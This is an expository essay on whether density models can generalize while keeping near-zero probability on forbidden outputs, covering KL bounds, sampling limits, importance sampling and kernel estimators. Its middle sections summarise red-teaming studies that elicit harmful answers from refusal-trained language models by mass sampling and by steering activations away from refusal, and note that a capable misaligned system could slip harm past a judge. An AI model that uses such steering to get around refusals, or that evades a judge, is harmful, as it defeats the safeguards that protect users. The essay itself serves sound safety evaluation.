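# Can a density model that generalizes well give negligible probability to the gaps between permitted data?

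## The question, and what counts as negligible

A density model assigns a probability to every possible output, and a computer can draw outputs from it with those probabilities. When outputs vary continuously, as the brightness of a pixel does, the model assigns a probability density instead, and the probability of a region is the density added up over that region. Language models are density models over strings of text. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until an image remains, are density models over images. People fit these models to examples but want them to produce outputs that aren't among the examples, since a text generator that could only repeat its training text would have little use.

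Some outputs, though, must not appear. A transport planner who fills a simulated city with invented residents does not want a four-year-old with a driving licence. Forbidden outputs are often close to permitted ones, or between them, since both four-year-olds and licence holders exist. The question is whether a model that gives probability to permitted outputs absent from its training data can also keep almost all probability out of the gaps, and what would justify a promise that it does.

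### Two intervals and the space between them

Suppose each output is a single number, and the permitted data are uniform on the two intervals [0,1] and [2,3]. The true distribution, p, then has density 1/2 on each interval and zero elsewhere. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of a distribution's support as the smallest closed set that holds all of its probability. The support of p is the two intervals together. For discrete outputs such as strings, the support is the set of outputs with positive probability.

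The gap between the intervals has length one, and its middle half, (1.25, 1.75), is the forbidden region, B. The strips on either side of B contain no data, but outputs there are permitted, so a model's density can taper off within them. The permitted region is the set of all outputs the model may produce, including those strips, so it is larger than the support. The forbidden mass of a model q, written q(B), is the probability that q gives to B, or the long-run share of its outputs that land there.

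The usual way to fit q is to minimise its log loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the density q gives to each example. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the example, p has a log loss of log 2, about 0.693 nats, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over [0,3] has a loss of log 3, about 1.099 nats. The difference, about 0.405 nats, is the model's excess loss. It equals the KL divergence KL(p||q), the average under p of log(p/q). Because the loss of p does not depend on the model, minimising log loss is equivalent to minimising this divergence whenever the divergence is finite.

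The penalty for probability in the forbidden region depends heavily on the direction of the KL divergence. KL(p||q) is infinite if the model q gives zero probability to any region where the data distribution p has some, but probability in the forbidden region increases it only by leaving less for the permitted data. The reverse divergence, KL(q||p), is infinite for any model that puts probability in the forbidden region. That seems like the right penalty, but computing it requires knowing p, and a developer has only a sample.

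The flat model on [0,3] has a forbidden mass of 1/6, and it is a natural result of fitting. In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) consider a learner that can output only a uniform distribution over a rectangle. The maximum-likelihood choice is the smallest rectangle that contains all the data, even if most of it is invalid space. In one dimension the rectangle is an interval, and the best fit is very nearly [0,3]. Within that family, the only way to avoid B is to give up one of the two data intervals. Hanneke and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between coverage, which depends on the probability a model gives to future true examples, and validity, the chance that an output is acceptable. They also cap the log loss, so a model that gives a stray example zero probability incurs only a finite loss.

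### Why generalization pulls the other way

A model generalizes if it gives probability to permitted outputs that its training sample does not contain. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) require both novelty (the outputs are not copies) and fidelity (they follow the true distribution). Pure noise has only novelty. A model that copies its training examples has fidelity without novelty, and it gives exactly zero probability to forbidden outputs, so a model can leave the gaps empty without generalizing. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) points out that a generative model with zero training loss typically reproduces its training examples, or small perturbations of them.

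The difficulty starts when the model has to assign probability to points outside its training sample. Suppose the sample is 10,000 points from the two intervals. It probably doesn't include 0.4371, which is permitted, and it doesn't include 1.5, which is forbidden. The sample alone gives no information about whether either number is permitted, so any model that treats them differently relies on an assumption about how examples bear on the points around them, for instance that points close to data are permitted.

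Diffusion models show the effect of such an assumption. They learn the score, which is the gradient of the log density. It gives the direction in which the log density rises fastest at each point, and how steeply it rises. Sampling starts from noise and follows the score toward higher density as the noise level falls. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) analyzes a case with two training points, at −1 and 1. Late in the process, the exact score leads every point left of zero to −1 and every point right of zero to 1, with a jump at zero, so the sampler returns one of the two training points. A neural network trained with regularization (a penalty that favours smoother functions) replaces the jump with a straight line of finite slope. Some samples still land on the two training points, but the others spread over the interval between them, with positive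 density everywhere in it.

Chen presents this as a simple form of creativity. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, observed much the same behaviour and called it hallucination. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from three narrow bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3, drew 100 million samples from it, and found some of them between the curves, where no training point lay. They also attribute this to a smoothed score, because the model learns a gradual change between neighbouring curves where the true score jumps. Whether these samples are creative or hallucinated depends on whether the region between the curves counts as permitted, which can't be determined from the training points alone.

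### Why a region may hold no data

Researchers who generate synthetic populations for transport models already have names for part of this problem. A sampling zero is a combination of attributes that exists in the real population but not in the survey sample. A structural zero is a combination that cannot exist, such as a child with a driving licence. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) aimed to give probability to sampling zeros while keeping the probability of structural zeros low. Kim and Bansal (2022), in *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, observed that deep generative models can produce sampling zeros but produce structural zeros as well.

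Sampling zeros can account for a large share of a population. Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq (2026), in *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes*, treated a Montreal travel survey of 162,588 people as a whole population and drew a 1% sample. The sample contained only 14.7% of the attribute combinations in the survey. Those were the common combinations and covered 78.2% of the people, so more than a fifth of the population had a profile that the model never saw. Coverage was lower in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (2025), where the sample contained 30,820 of 264,005 combinations, which accounted for 56.35% of the population's records. A model that treated every combination missing from the sample as prohibited could not generate these unseen profiles, which is a large part of its purpose.

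A model can improve on both aims at once. Abbasi and colleagues added terms to the training loss that push a generator to spread its outputs more widely. Compared with the plain model, feasibility rose by 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points, and recovery of unseen valid combinations rose by 6.6 to 10.0. But the terms are soft penalties, which the researchers say cannot guarantee that every impossible profile is removed. The researchers counted a combination as feasible only if it occurred at least once in the full survey, which reached about 4% of the region's residents, so some "infeasible" profiles may describe actual Montrealers whom the survey missed.

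There is a further reason for a hole in the data, which the transport literature has no need for: somebody removed the content on purpose. The source produces it, and might produce a lot of it, but a curator took it out because the model must not (whether removal achieves this is a separate matter). The three cases call for different behaviour from the model:

| Why the region is empty | Does the source produce such outputs? | What the model should give it |
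|---|---|---|
| Impossible in the source | No | Nothing |
| Possible but unsampled | Yes, rarely | Its true probability |
| Removed on purpose | Yes, perhaps often | Nothing, by rule |

We may not be able to distinguish these cases from the sample alone. If the stretch from 1.25 to 1.75 were permitted and held one millionth of the true probability, a sample of 10,000 would miss it 99 times in 100. A sample that missed it would look just like one drawn when the stretch was impossible, or when a filter had removed every point in it.

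### Zero, zero eventually, or small enough

"Negligible" can stand for three requirements of quite different strength.

The strictest standard is q(B) = 0 exactly. Many common models fail it by construction. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere on the line, so a model built as a sum of Gaussians gives some probability to every interval, however remote. The true distribution in the experiment of Aithal and colleagues is also positive everywhere, so they count a point as outside the support when its true density falls below a vanishingly small cutoff. Drawing samples cannot confirm an exact zero, so a claim of one has to rest on how the model is built. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that with n draws, an event much rarer than 1/n almost always shows a count of zero, so probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ look the same.

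A weaker requirement is that q(B) tends to zero as the training set grows without limit. Many results in statistical theory take this form. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues describe the idealised setting in which theorists often work, with infinite data, arbitrarily flexible models and exact optimisation. They treat success there as a necessary condition, because a model that fails even then has no hope in practice. The limit is therefore useful for ruling models out, but much less useful for approving one, because it doesn't show how large q(B) is for a model trained on finite data. If q(B) were 1/log n after n training examples, it would tend to zero but still be almost 5% after a billion examples. In the bell-curve experiment, the share of in-between samples did fall with more training data, but a buyer of the model would need to know how fast it falls.

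That leaves a stated threshold, q(B) ≤ ε, and the threshold has to come from the use. Over N independent outputs the expected number of forbidden ones is Nε, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which is close to 1 − e^(−Nε) when ε is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the case of a million queries a day at a probability of one in a million, which gives one harmful output a day on average. (The chance of seeing at least one on a given day is then about 63%.)

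A service that produces a million outputs a day is now modest in size. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts its users at more than 1 billion. The table assumes one output per message.

| Forbidden mass | Expected forbidden outputs in a billion | Chance of at least one in a billion | Expected in a year at 2.5 billion a day |
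|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | practically certain | about 900,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 63% | about 900 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.1% | about 0.9 |

A forbidden mass of 10⁻¹² is therefore easily small enough for a single run of a billion outputs, but it gives roughly one failure a year at the scale of the largest chatbot. Keeping the chance of any failure in a year to one in a thousand at that scale would require a forbidden mass near 10⁻¹⁵. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into "eventual certainties", and the last column shows how soon this would happen.

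Which row is good enough depends on the harm. A thousand failures in a billion outputs would be an excellent record if the failures were images of hands with six fingers, but not if they were working recipes for a nerve agent. The arithmetic assumes that each output is drawn independently from the unmodified q. People who steer the model, or who draw many outputs and keep the one that scores best, change the distribution to which ε applies.

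### The short answer

A smooth model does not have to fill a gap. For the two intervals, a model can have density 0.4 on both and fall in a straight line to zero over a distance of 0.25 at each of the four ends. The total probability is 1, and the two inner ramps reach zero exactly at the edges of B, so q(B) = 0. The density's Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which its value can change as its input changes, is 1.6. The excess loss is log(0.5/0.4), or 0.223 nats, and steeper ramps reduce it. With ramps of width 0.01, the excess loss is about 0.01 nats and the Lipschitz constant is about 50. Rounding off the corners would give the density derivatives of every order and still keep q(B) = 0.

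Some restrictions on the model do force probability into the gap. If the density has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and is at least 0.45 at the inner edges of the data (the points 1 and 2), it cannot drop fast enough to keep probability out of B, and at least 4% falls there. A kernel density estimator, which places a bump on each data point, fills the gap if the bumps are wide and leaves it nearly empty if they are narrow.

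Many neural generators face a different restriction. They turn random noise into outputs by a continuous function, so if the noise comes from a connected space, a generator that reaches both intervals must also reach every value between them. Zhang (2019), in *Data Interpolations in Deep Generative Models under Non-Simply-Connected Manifold Topology*, concludes that such models inevitably include the holes in a dataset as valid regions, but adds that maximum-likelihood training makes the density there low. Whether the probability of the gaps is negligible then depends on whether that density is low enough to meet the 10⁻¹² threshold.

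Locating the gap is harder than leaving it empty. In the one-dimensional example, a sample of 10,000 points reveals the hole from 1 to 2, because neighbouring points within an interval are rarely more than about 0.002 apart. But the sample doesn't show that the hole is forbidden, or that tolerance ends at 1.25. With enough data and regular structure, a model can still learn a lot about what is permitted from permitted examples. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports on diffusion models trained on strings from a synthetic grammar. With fewer than 4,096 training strings, the models produced valid strings only by copying. With more, they went through a phase of producing new strings with few errors before they began copying. The models did generalize in that phase, but a low error rate in such an experiment is still far above one in a billion.

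Hanneke and colleagues argue that some limits are inherent in any model trained without a validity oracle, a procedure that tells the learner whether a given output is invalid. In the example, someone has to supply the numbers 1.25 and 1.75.

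## What test loss and test samples can show

To assess a finished model's forbidden mass, q(B), one can compute its log loss on held-out examples from the true distribution p, or draw samples from the model q and inspect them. The samples give direct evidence about q(B), while the log loss reflects it only because any probability placed on B is unavailable to the permitted data.

### How excess loss limits forbidden mass

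Suppose the true distribution gives B no probability. Take the model q, delete whatever it puts in B, and scale up the rest until it sums to 1 again. Call the result q′. Outside B, q equals (1 − q(B)) times q′, and every example from p lies outside B, so

KL(p||q) = KL(p||q′) − log(1 − q(B)).

A KL divergence is never negative, so KL(p||q) ≥ −log(1 − q(B)). Rearranged, this is

q(B) ≤ 1 − e^(−KL(p||q)).

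The left side of the first equation is the excess loss. If it goes to zero, so does the forbidden mass, regardless of the architecture or the number of dimensions in the data. So good generalization, as measured by log loss, limits the probability in the gaps, and a perfect fit would reduce it to zero.

Excess loss alone can't give a tighter limit. If a model draws from p with probability 1 − ε and from some distribution on B with probability ε, its q′ is p itself, so the two sides of the bound are equal. The flat model on [0,3] from the earlier example has an excess loss of 0.405 nats, which allows a forbidden mass of up to 1/3. It puts exactly 1/3 of its probability where p has none, but only half of that lies in B, because the strips on either side of B are permitted. The model with sloping ramps has an excess loss of 0.223 nats, which allows 0.2, although its forbidden mass is zero. Both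 limits are higher than the actual forbidden mass because probability on permitted outputs that p never produces raises the loss just as much as probability on forbidden outputs.

By the same equation, removing a forbidden mass of one in a million lowers a model's average loss by only about a millionth of a nat per example. Almost any improvement in the fit to ordinary data lowers it by more.

The derivation fails if p gives B some probability, as it surely does for raw web text and many kinds of forbidden content. A model that fits p perfectly then has zero excess loss and produces that content as often as the source does. If the dataset is filtered, p must be the distribution after filtering, which includes whatever the filter missed.

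### Why a good test score is weak evidence

Developers usually report a language model's loss per token, where a token is a word or part of one. An excess loss of only 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 1,000-token document. The bound then allows a forbidden mass of 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so most of the documents the model generates could be forbidden. For the bound to fall to 10⁻⁶, the excess loss must be about 10⁻⁶ nats for the whole document, or 10⁻⁹ nats per token.

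A model can have a good test loss even if nearly all its samples are noise. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a mixture that draws from an excellent model 1% of the time and from white noise the other 99%. On any image, the mixture's density is at least a hundredth of the excellent model's, so its log loss is higher by at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats. For the small colour images in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the log-likelihoods of rival models can differ by thousands of nats. Each of these images has 3,072 colour values, so the mixture's extra loss is at most about 0.0015 nats per value.

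If the bad component produces near-copies of training images instead of noise, 99% of the samples look real, and the loss again rises by at most 4.61 nats. A lookup table of training images, blurred imperceptibly, also produces convincing pictures but has a very poor loss on new images. Theis and colleagues conclude from such examples that log-likelihood and the look of the samples are largely independent in high dimensions.

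These calculations assume that the excess loss is known, but a test score estimates only the model's total loss, which is the excess plus the entropy of p (the loss p itself would have). In the two-interval example the entropy is log 2 because the example fixes p, but nobody knows the entropy of English text or of photographs to anything like a millionth of a nat. The bound on q(B) needs an upper limit on the excess, and comparing the model with a better one gives only a lower limit. If the better model's expected loss is lower by 5 nats per document, the first model's excess is at least 5 nats, but it could be 50.

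Sampling noise also limits what test loss can show, because some documents are much harder to predict than others. If the loss per document has a standard deviation of 100 nats, the average over a million documents has a standard error of 100/√1,000,000, or 0.1 nats. Even someone who knew the entropy exactly could not reliably distinguish an excess of zero from an excess of 0.1 nats, and an excess of 0.1 nats allows a forbidden mass of almost 10%. Reducing the standard error to 10⁻⁶ nats would take 10¹⁶ documents. Scoring two models on the same documents cancels much of this noise, but nobody can run p to make that comparison.

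In general, no fixed number of test documents is enough to establish that a model's true excess loss is small. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, prove that no procedure can use a finite sample to reliably rank two models by KL divergence, even approximately. Their construction uses two models that differ only on two rare outputs. One model gives the first output probability η and the second ηe^(−M), and the other model swaps these probabilities. If either model is the truth, the other has a KL divergence of about ηM. For any sample size, one can choose η so small that neither output is likely to appear in the sample, and then M so large that ηM is enormous. The wrong model's test score would look excellent, but its true excess loss, which the bound requires, could be a thousand nats.

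An output that p never produces can't occur in held-out data, so test loss doesn't show how a model distributes probability among such outputs. A misleading score therefore looks like any other good score, and may match the best competitor's to three decimal places.

Aiyer and colleagues do show that a simpler measurement, the average of any bounded test, can be estimated to within ε from a number of examples that grows as 1/ε². Such a test can check a yes-or-no property of the output, such as whether it is forbidden. Held-out data from p never contains forbidden outputs, so this test is useful when applied to the model's own samples.

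### What a clean run of samples shows

If n outputs are drawn independently from q, the chance that none is forbidden is (1 − q(B))^n, where q(B) is the probability of a forbidden output. When q(B) is small, this is close to e^(−n·q(B)), which drops below 5% once n·q(B) exceeds log 20, or about 3. So if all n outputs are checked and none is forbidden, q(B) is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one output is forbidden, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

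| Forbidden mass to rule out | Excess loss that would be low enough, per token of a 1,000-token document | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ nats | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ nats | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² nats | 3 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ nats | 3 trillion |

Sampling is the better tool because three million samples is an ordinary computing job for a small model, while nobody can measure an excess loss of 10⁻⁹ nats per token. Neither method is feasible for the last row, where sampling would require three trillion outputs. Generating that many would take more than three years at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume.

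The rule assumes nothing about p or the model's architecture. It does assume that the samples come from the same distribution as the model's outputs in use, with the same prompts and settings. It also assumes that the developer tests only once. Suppose a developer adjusts the model after each failure and tests again, going through twenty versions. If each version has a forbidden mass of exactly 3/n, on average one will pass by luck.

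The other requirement is a detector that recognises forbidden outputs. For the two intervals, a program only has to check whether a number lies between 1.25 and 1.75. For text, the detector is usually another language model. If it catches a fraction s of the forbidden outputs, the limit becomes 3/(sn), so a detector that misses half of them only doubles the limit. An unknown miss rate worries me more than a known one, because a detector may catch nearly everything in the categories on which people tested it and nothing in a category that nobody thought of.

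A detector that wrongly flags one permitted output in 10,000 will flag about 300 in a clean run of three million, and people must read all of them before they can call the run clean. Angell and colleagues say that their judge's mistakes are a source of error in their estimates, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge misses.

They also show that a short run of tests without a harmful answer can mislead. They gave 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse them, without trying to trick the models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took one answer per request, choosing the likeliest token at every step. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4 the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%, and for Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B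 tied with Llama-3.1-8B on the single-answer test, but after 10,000 samples it had given a harmful answer to fewer of the requests, 63.9%.

### Importance sampling

Researchers use importance sampling to estimate probabilities too small for plain sampling. They draw samples from a different distribution, the proposal r, under which forbidden outputs are common. They give each forbidden sample x the weight q(x)/r(x) and every other sample a weight of zero, then average the weights. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, as long as r gives some probability to every forbidden output that q can produce.

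Suppose a model spreads a forbidden mass of 10⁻⁹ evenly over the interval from 1.25 to 1.75. Plain sampling would need about a billion draws to produce one forbidden number. If r is uniform on that interval, every draw is forbidden and has a weight of exactly 10⁻⁹, so a single draw gives the right answer. But if r covers only the left half, every draw has a weight of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The estimate is then half the true value, but its estimated error is zero because all the weights are equal.

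Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into the corresponding parts. With n draws, the variance of the estimate is

(q(B)²/n) × [(1 − r(B))/r(B) + χ²/r(B)].

The first term is large if the proposal rarely produces forbidden outputs. In the second, χ² measures how far the proposal distorts the relative probabilities of outputs within B. The most damaging outputs are those that r almost never produces but q produces fairly often relative to other outputs in B. They have huge weights but seldom appear in a sample, so a finite batch can make χ² look small when it is large. Yang and colleagues write that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths."

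Importance sampling can still greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Angell and colleagues build their proposals by adding a vector to a model's internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse, and mixing the result with the original model to limit the importance weights. Their estimates match those from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 draws are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Below that, 10,000 plain samples are too few to check the estimates. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². The most harmful of 25 rewordings had an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero for the original wording and 0.14 for one rewording. Even a correct estimate therefore applies only to one wording of one request. The method also requires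 access to the model's weights.

Yang and colleagues estimated even smaller probabilities. They trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original, and used the copy as the proposal. They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For one family of events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, a model of about 120 million parameters, the 95th-percentile error for events below 10⁻⁷ averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. A true probability of 10⁻⁸ might therefore be estimated as roughly 10⁻⁹. This is far better than a count of zero, but a developer who needs to keep a probability below a threshold would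 want a safety margin of at least a factor of 16.

### How the estimates go wrong

The most common visible failure is an estimate of exactly zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* introduced a benchmark for estimating how often a given token is a deterministic model's top output on random inputs. The researchers ran three small transformers on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to obtain reference values, and chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could then run the model 65,536 times. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that trigger the token, did best. But the researchers adjusted every method's estimates before scoring, partly because their error measure was undefined at zero. The adjustment used a curve fitted to the reference probabilities, which a developer with a new model would not have.

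*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison in 2026 with an error measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so it needs no such adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the importance samplers often found no triggering input and returned zero. The reference values are also imprecise for such rare tokens, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ is estimated from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%.

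A sampling method can return zero even when the event isn't very rare. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on requests about illegal goods. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to these requests in 0.25% of 10,000 plain samples. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which steers partly written answers toward the event, returned exactly zero in all five runs of 1,024 samples. A run of 1,024 plain samples would have found at least one harmful answer about 92% of the time.

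Their own method draws every token from the original model. At intervals it sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies those in groups that look promising, discards some from crowded groups, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups. On a story-writing task with a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the averages of its three best versions over 40 runs came within 5% of the reference. Single runs were much less reliable, with a standard deviation of at least 2 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability itself. The best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. With random groups, about nine runs in ten returned zero, which an unbiased method can do if occasional large overestimates balance the zeros in the average.

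Changing the definition of B causes a different error. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as forbidden, and reused their existing samples. The two methods with purpose-built proposals gave estimates about 60% too low, because their proposals concentrated on the old, narrower event. The group-based method's estimates were off by 1% to 14%. Someone who widened a safety policy after testing and reused the old samples would still get a plausible number, with no sign of the error.

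### Extrapolation

A method that must find a forbidden output before it can estimate that output's probability fails when the search is too hard. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. The researchers tried something similar on ordinary models. They recorded a model's internal state on n inputs, split each state into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part to get n² artificial states. With 65,536 real states, this gives more than four billion artificial states.

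The recombination is valid only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. In the 2026 comparison, this method avoided estimates of zero but overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces a less biased method, which approaches the event through a series of easier thresholds, but its errors vary more from token to token. The new method samples from a distribution fitted to the model's internal states, and some of the sampled states may not correspond to any actual input. If underestimates are much worse than overestimates, the older method scores better because it errs on the high side. Neither method yields a certificate, meaning a proven upper limit on the probability.

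*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of test queries to estimate how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce an unwanted behaviour. The method measures the probability of that behaviour for each test query, then transforms the probabilities to a scale on which extreme-value theory predicts that the largest ones fall on a straight line. It fits a line to the top ten and extends it to the larger set. With 100 to 1,000 test queries and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

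Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword, and the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. They forecast for up to about a thousand times as many queries as the test set contains, assuming that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

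For the forecast to hold, the line also has to stay straight beyond the last point. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that switches off a model's refusals. A test set of 1,000 queries would almost certainly contain no such query, and the ten largest probabilities could still lie along a line that extrapolates to a negligible risk.

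## Fitting a smooth density: when the gap stays empty and when it fills

No feasible number of samples can confirm a forbidden mass of 10⁻¹², but for some models anyone who knows where B is can calculate the forbidden mass from the model's formula. The kernel density estimator is the standard example. It places a bump of probability (the kernel) on every training point and averages the bumps:

q(x) = (1/(n·h^d)) · Σ K((x − Xᵢ)/h).

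Here X₁, …, Xₙ are the training points, d is the number of dimensions, the kernel K gives the shape of the bump, and the bandwidth h sets its width. Sampling from q means picking a training point at random and adding noise with the kernel's shape. Each sample is therefore a noisy copy of a training point, and the estimator generalizes only as far as the noise reaches.

### Choosing the bandwidth

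When the bandwidth h is small, q has a spike at each training point, so a new sample would move the spikes. A large bandwidth makes q vary little between samples, but it flattens the peaks of the true density and fills its valleys. *Selected Topics in Statistical Computing* (2020) shows that, for a smooth density in one dimension, the bias (the average error) grows as h² and the variance falls roughly as 1/(nh). The mean squared error is therefore about h⁴ + 1/(nh), up to constants, and is smallest when h is proportional to n^(−1/5). In a gap, the bias can only be upward because the true density there is zero.

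In the two-interval example, suppose the kernel is zero beyond a distance h. Every training point lies in [0,1] or [2,3], so if h is at most 0.25, no bump reaches into B, and q(B) = 0 exactly, whatever the sample. The model still generalizes, because with 10,000 training points, any h between 0.002 (about the widest spacing between neighbours) and 0.25 gives positive density to practically all of both intervals.

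Log loss is lowest at a bandwidth h well inside that range. For a box-shaped kernel, the excess loss is roughly 0.61h + 1/(2nh) nats. The first term comes from probability that leaks out at the four ends, and the second from the unevenness of a random sample. With n = 10,000 points, the sum is smallest near h = 0.009, where it is about 0.011 nats.

A Gaussian kernel always puts some probability in B. Averaged over training samples, the forbidden mass is almost exactly h·(φ(c) − c·Q(c)), where c = 0.25/h, φ is the standard normal density and Q(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds c. The table gives some values, and its last column sets h by a common rule of thumb, 1.06·σ·n^(−1/5), where σ is the standard deviation of the data (1.04 here).

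| Bandwidth | Forbidden mass with a Gaussian kernel | Training points at which the rule of thumb gives this bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 5,100 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 163,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.2 million |
| 0.04 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 16 million |
| 0.03 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 67 million |

With 10,000 points, the rule of thumb gives a bandwidth of 0.175 and a forbidden mass of about 0.6%. The rule works poorly here because it assumes a single bell curve, while the standard deviation of these data mostly reflects the distance between the intervals. The bandwidth that minimises the squared error for the true, sharp-edged density is about 1.1/√n, or 0.011, which gives a forbidden mass below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Test loss is a useful guide here because it would lead us to choose the narrower bandwidth, which has an excess loss of about 0.013 nats, compared with 0.17 for the wider one.

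### What smoothness forces and what it doesn't

A kernel can be zero beyond a finite distance and still be smooth everywhere. The function exp(−1/(1 − x²)), set to zero wherever |x| is 1 or more, has derivatives of every order, and all of them are zero at −1 and 1. Scaled to integrate to 1, it is a valid kernel. The resulting q is infinitely smooth and still has q(B) = 0 for every bandwidth up to 0.25.

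Analyticity is a stronger property, and it does rule out a density of exactly zero across a gap. A function is analytic if it equals its own Taylor series near every point, as the density of a finite mixture of Gaussians does. If an analytic function is zero on any interval of the line, all its derivatives are zero there too. Those derivatives determine the whole function, so it must be zero everywhere, which a density cannot be. In practice, the nonzero probability in the gap may not matter. A forbidden mass of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, as in the last row of the table, would lead to one forbidden output in about eight million years at 2.5 billion outputs a day.

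A cap on how fast the density can change is a more serious restriction. Suppose the density has height a at both edges of a gap and a Lipschitz constant of L. At a distance u from an edge it is at least a − Lu, so it can't reach zero within a distance less than a/L. If the gap's width w is less than 2a/L, the density stays above zero throughout, and the gap holds a probability of at least aw − Lw²/4. For a gap 0.01 wide between data of density 1/2, L must be at least 100 for the density to reach zero even at the midpoint. Keeping all of B empty is harder than reaching zero at one point. In the two-interval example, the density must fall from 1/2 to zero within the strip of width 0.25, so L must be at least 2.

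Statisticians usually work with a broader family of such caps, indexed by the Hölder exponent β. For β up to 1, a density in the family changes by at most L|x − y|^β between any two points. For larger β the density has derivatives, and it departs from its Taylor polynomial by at most L|x − y|^β. At the edge of an empty interval the density and those derivatives are all zero, so at a distance u from the edge the density is at most L·u^β. To get from 1/2 to zero within a strip of 0.25, a density therefore needs L to be at least 2 if β = 1, at least 8 if β = 2, and at least 524,288 if β = 10. A model can have as many derivatives as its designer likes and leave the gap empty, provided nobody also insists that the derivatives be small. (A cap on how fast a learned score can change has related effects in neural generators.)

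The bound L·u^β also means that a smooth density has few permitted outputs near the edge of its support, and fewer still for larger β, so the edge is hard to find from data.

### Estimating the support

Without the number 0.25, which somebody has supplied so far, a developer might try to learn from the training points where the permitted outputs end. *A Plug-in Approach to Support Estimation* (Cuevas and Fraiman, 1997) describes a very simple method that Devroye and Wise studied in 1980. The method draws a ball of some radius around each training point and takes the union of the balls. One use is to detect abnormal behaviour in a system by raising an alarm when a new observation falls outside the union. In the two-interval example, a radius of 0.01 gives the two intervals, each slightly too long at both ends.

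Some other estimators fill the gap by design. The convex hull, the smallest set without dents or holes that contains the data, would be very nearly [0,3]. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, 2026) criticize methods that use hulls to predict where a robot or vehicle might end up, because a hull fills holes and merges separate pieces.

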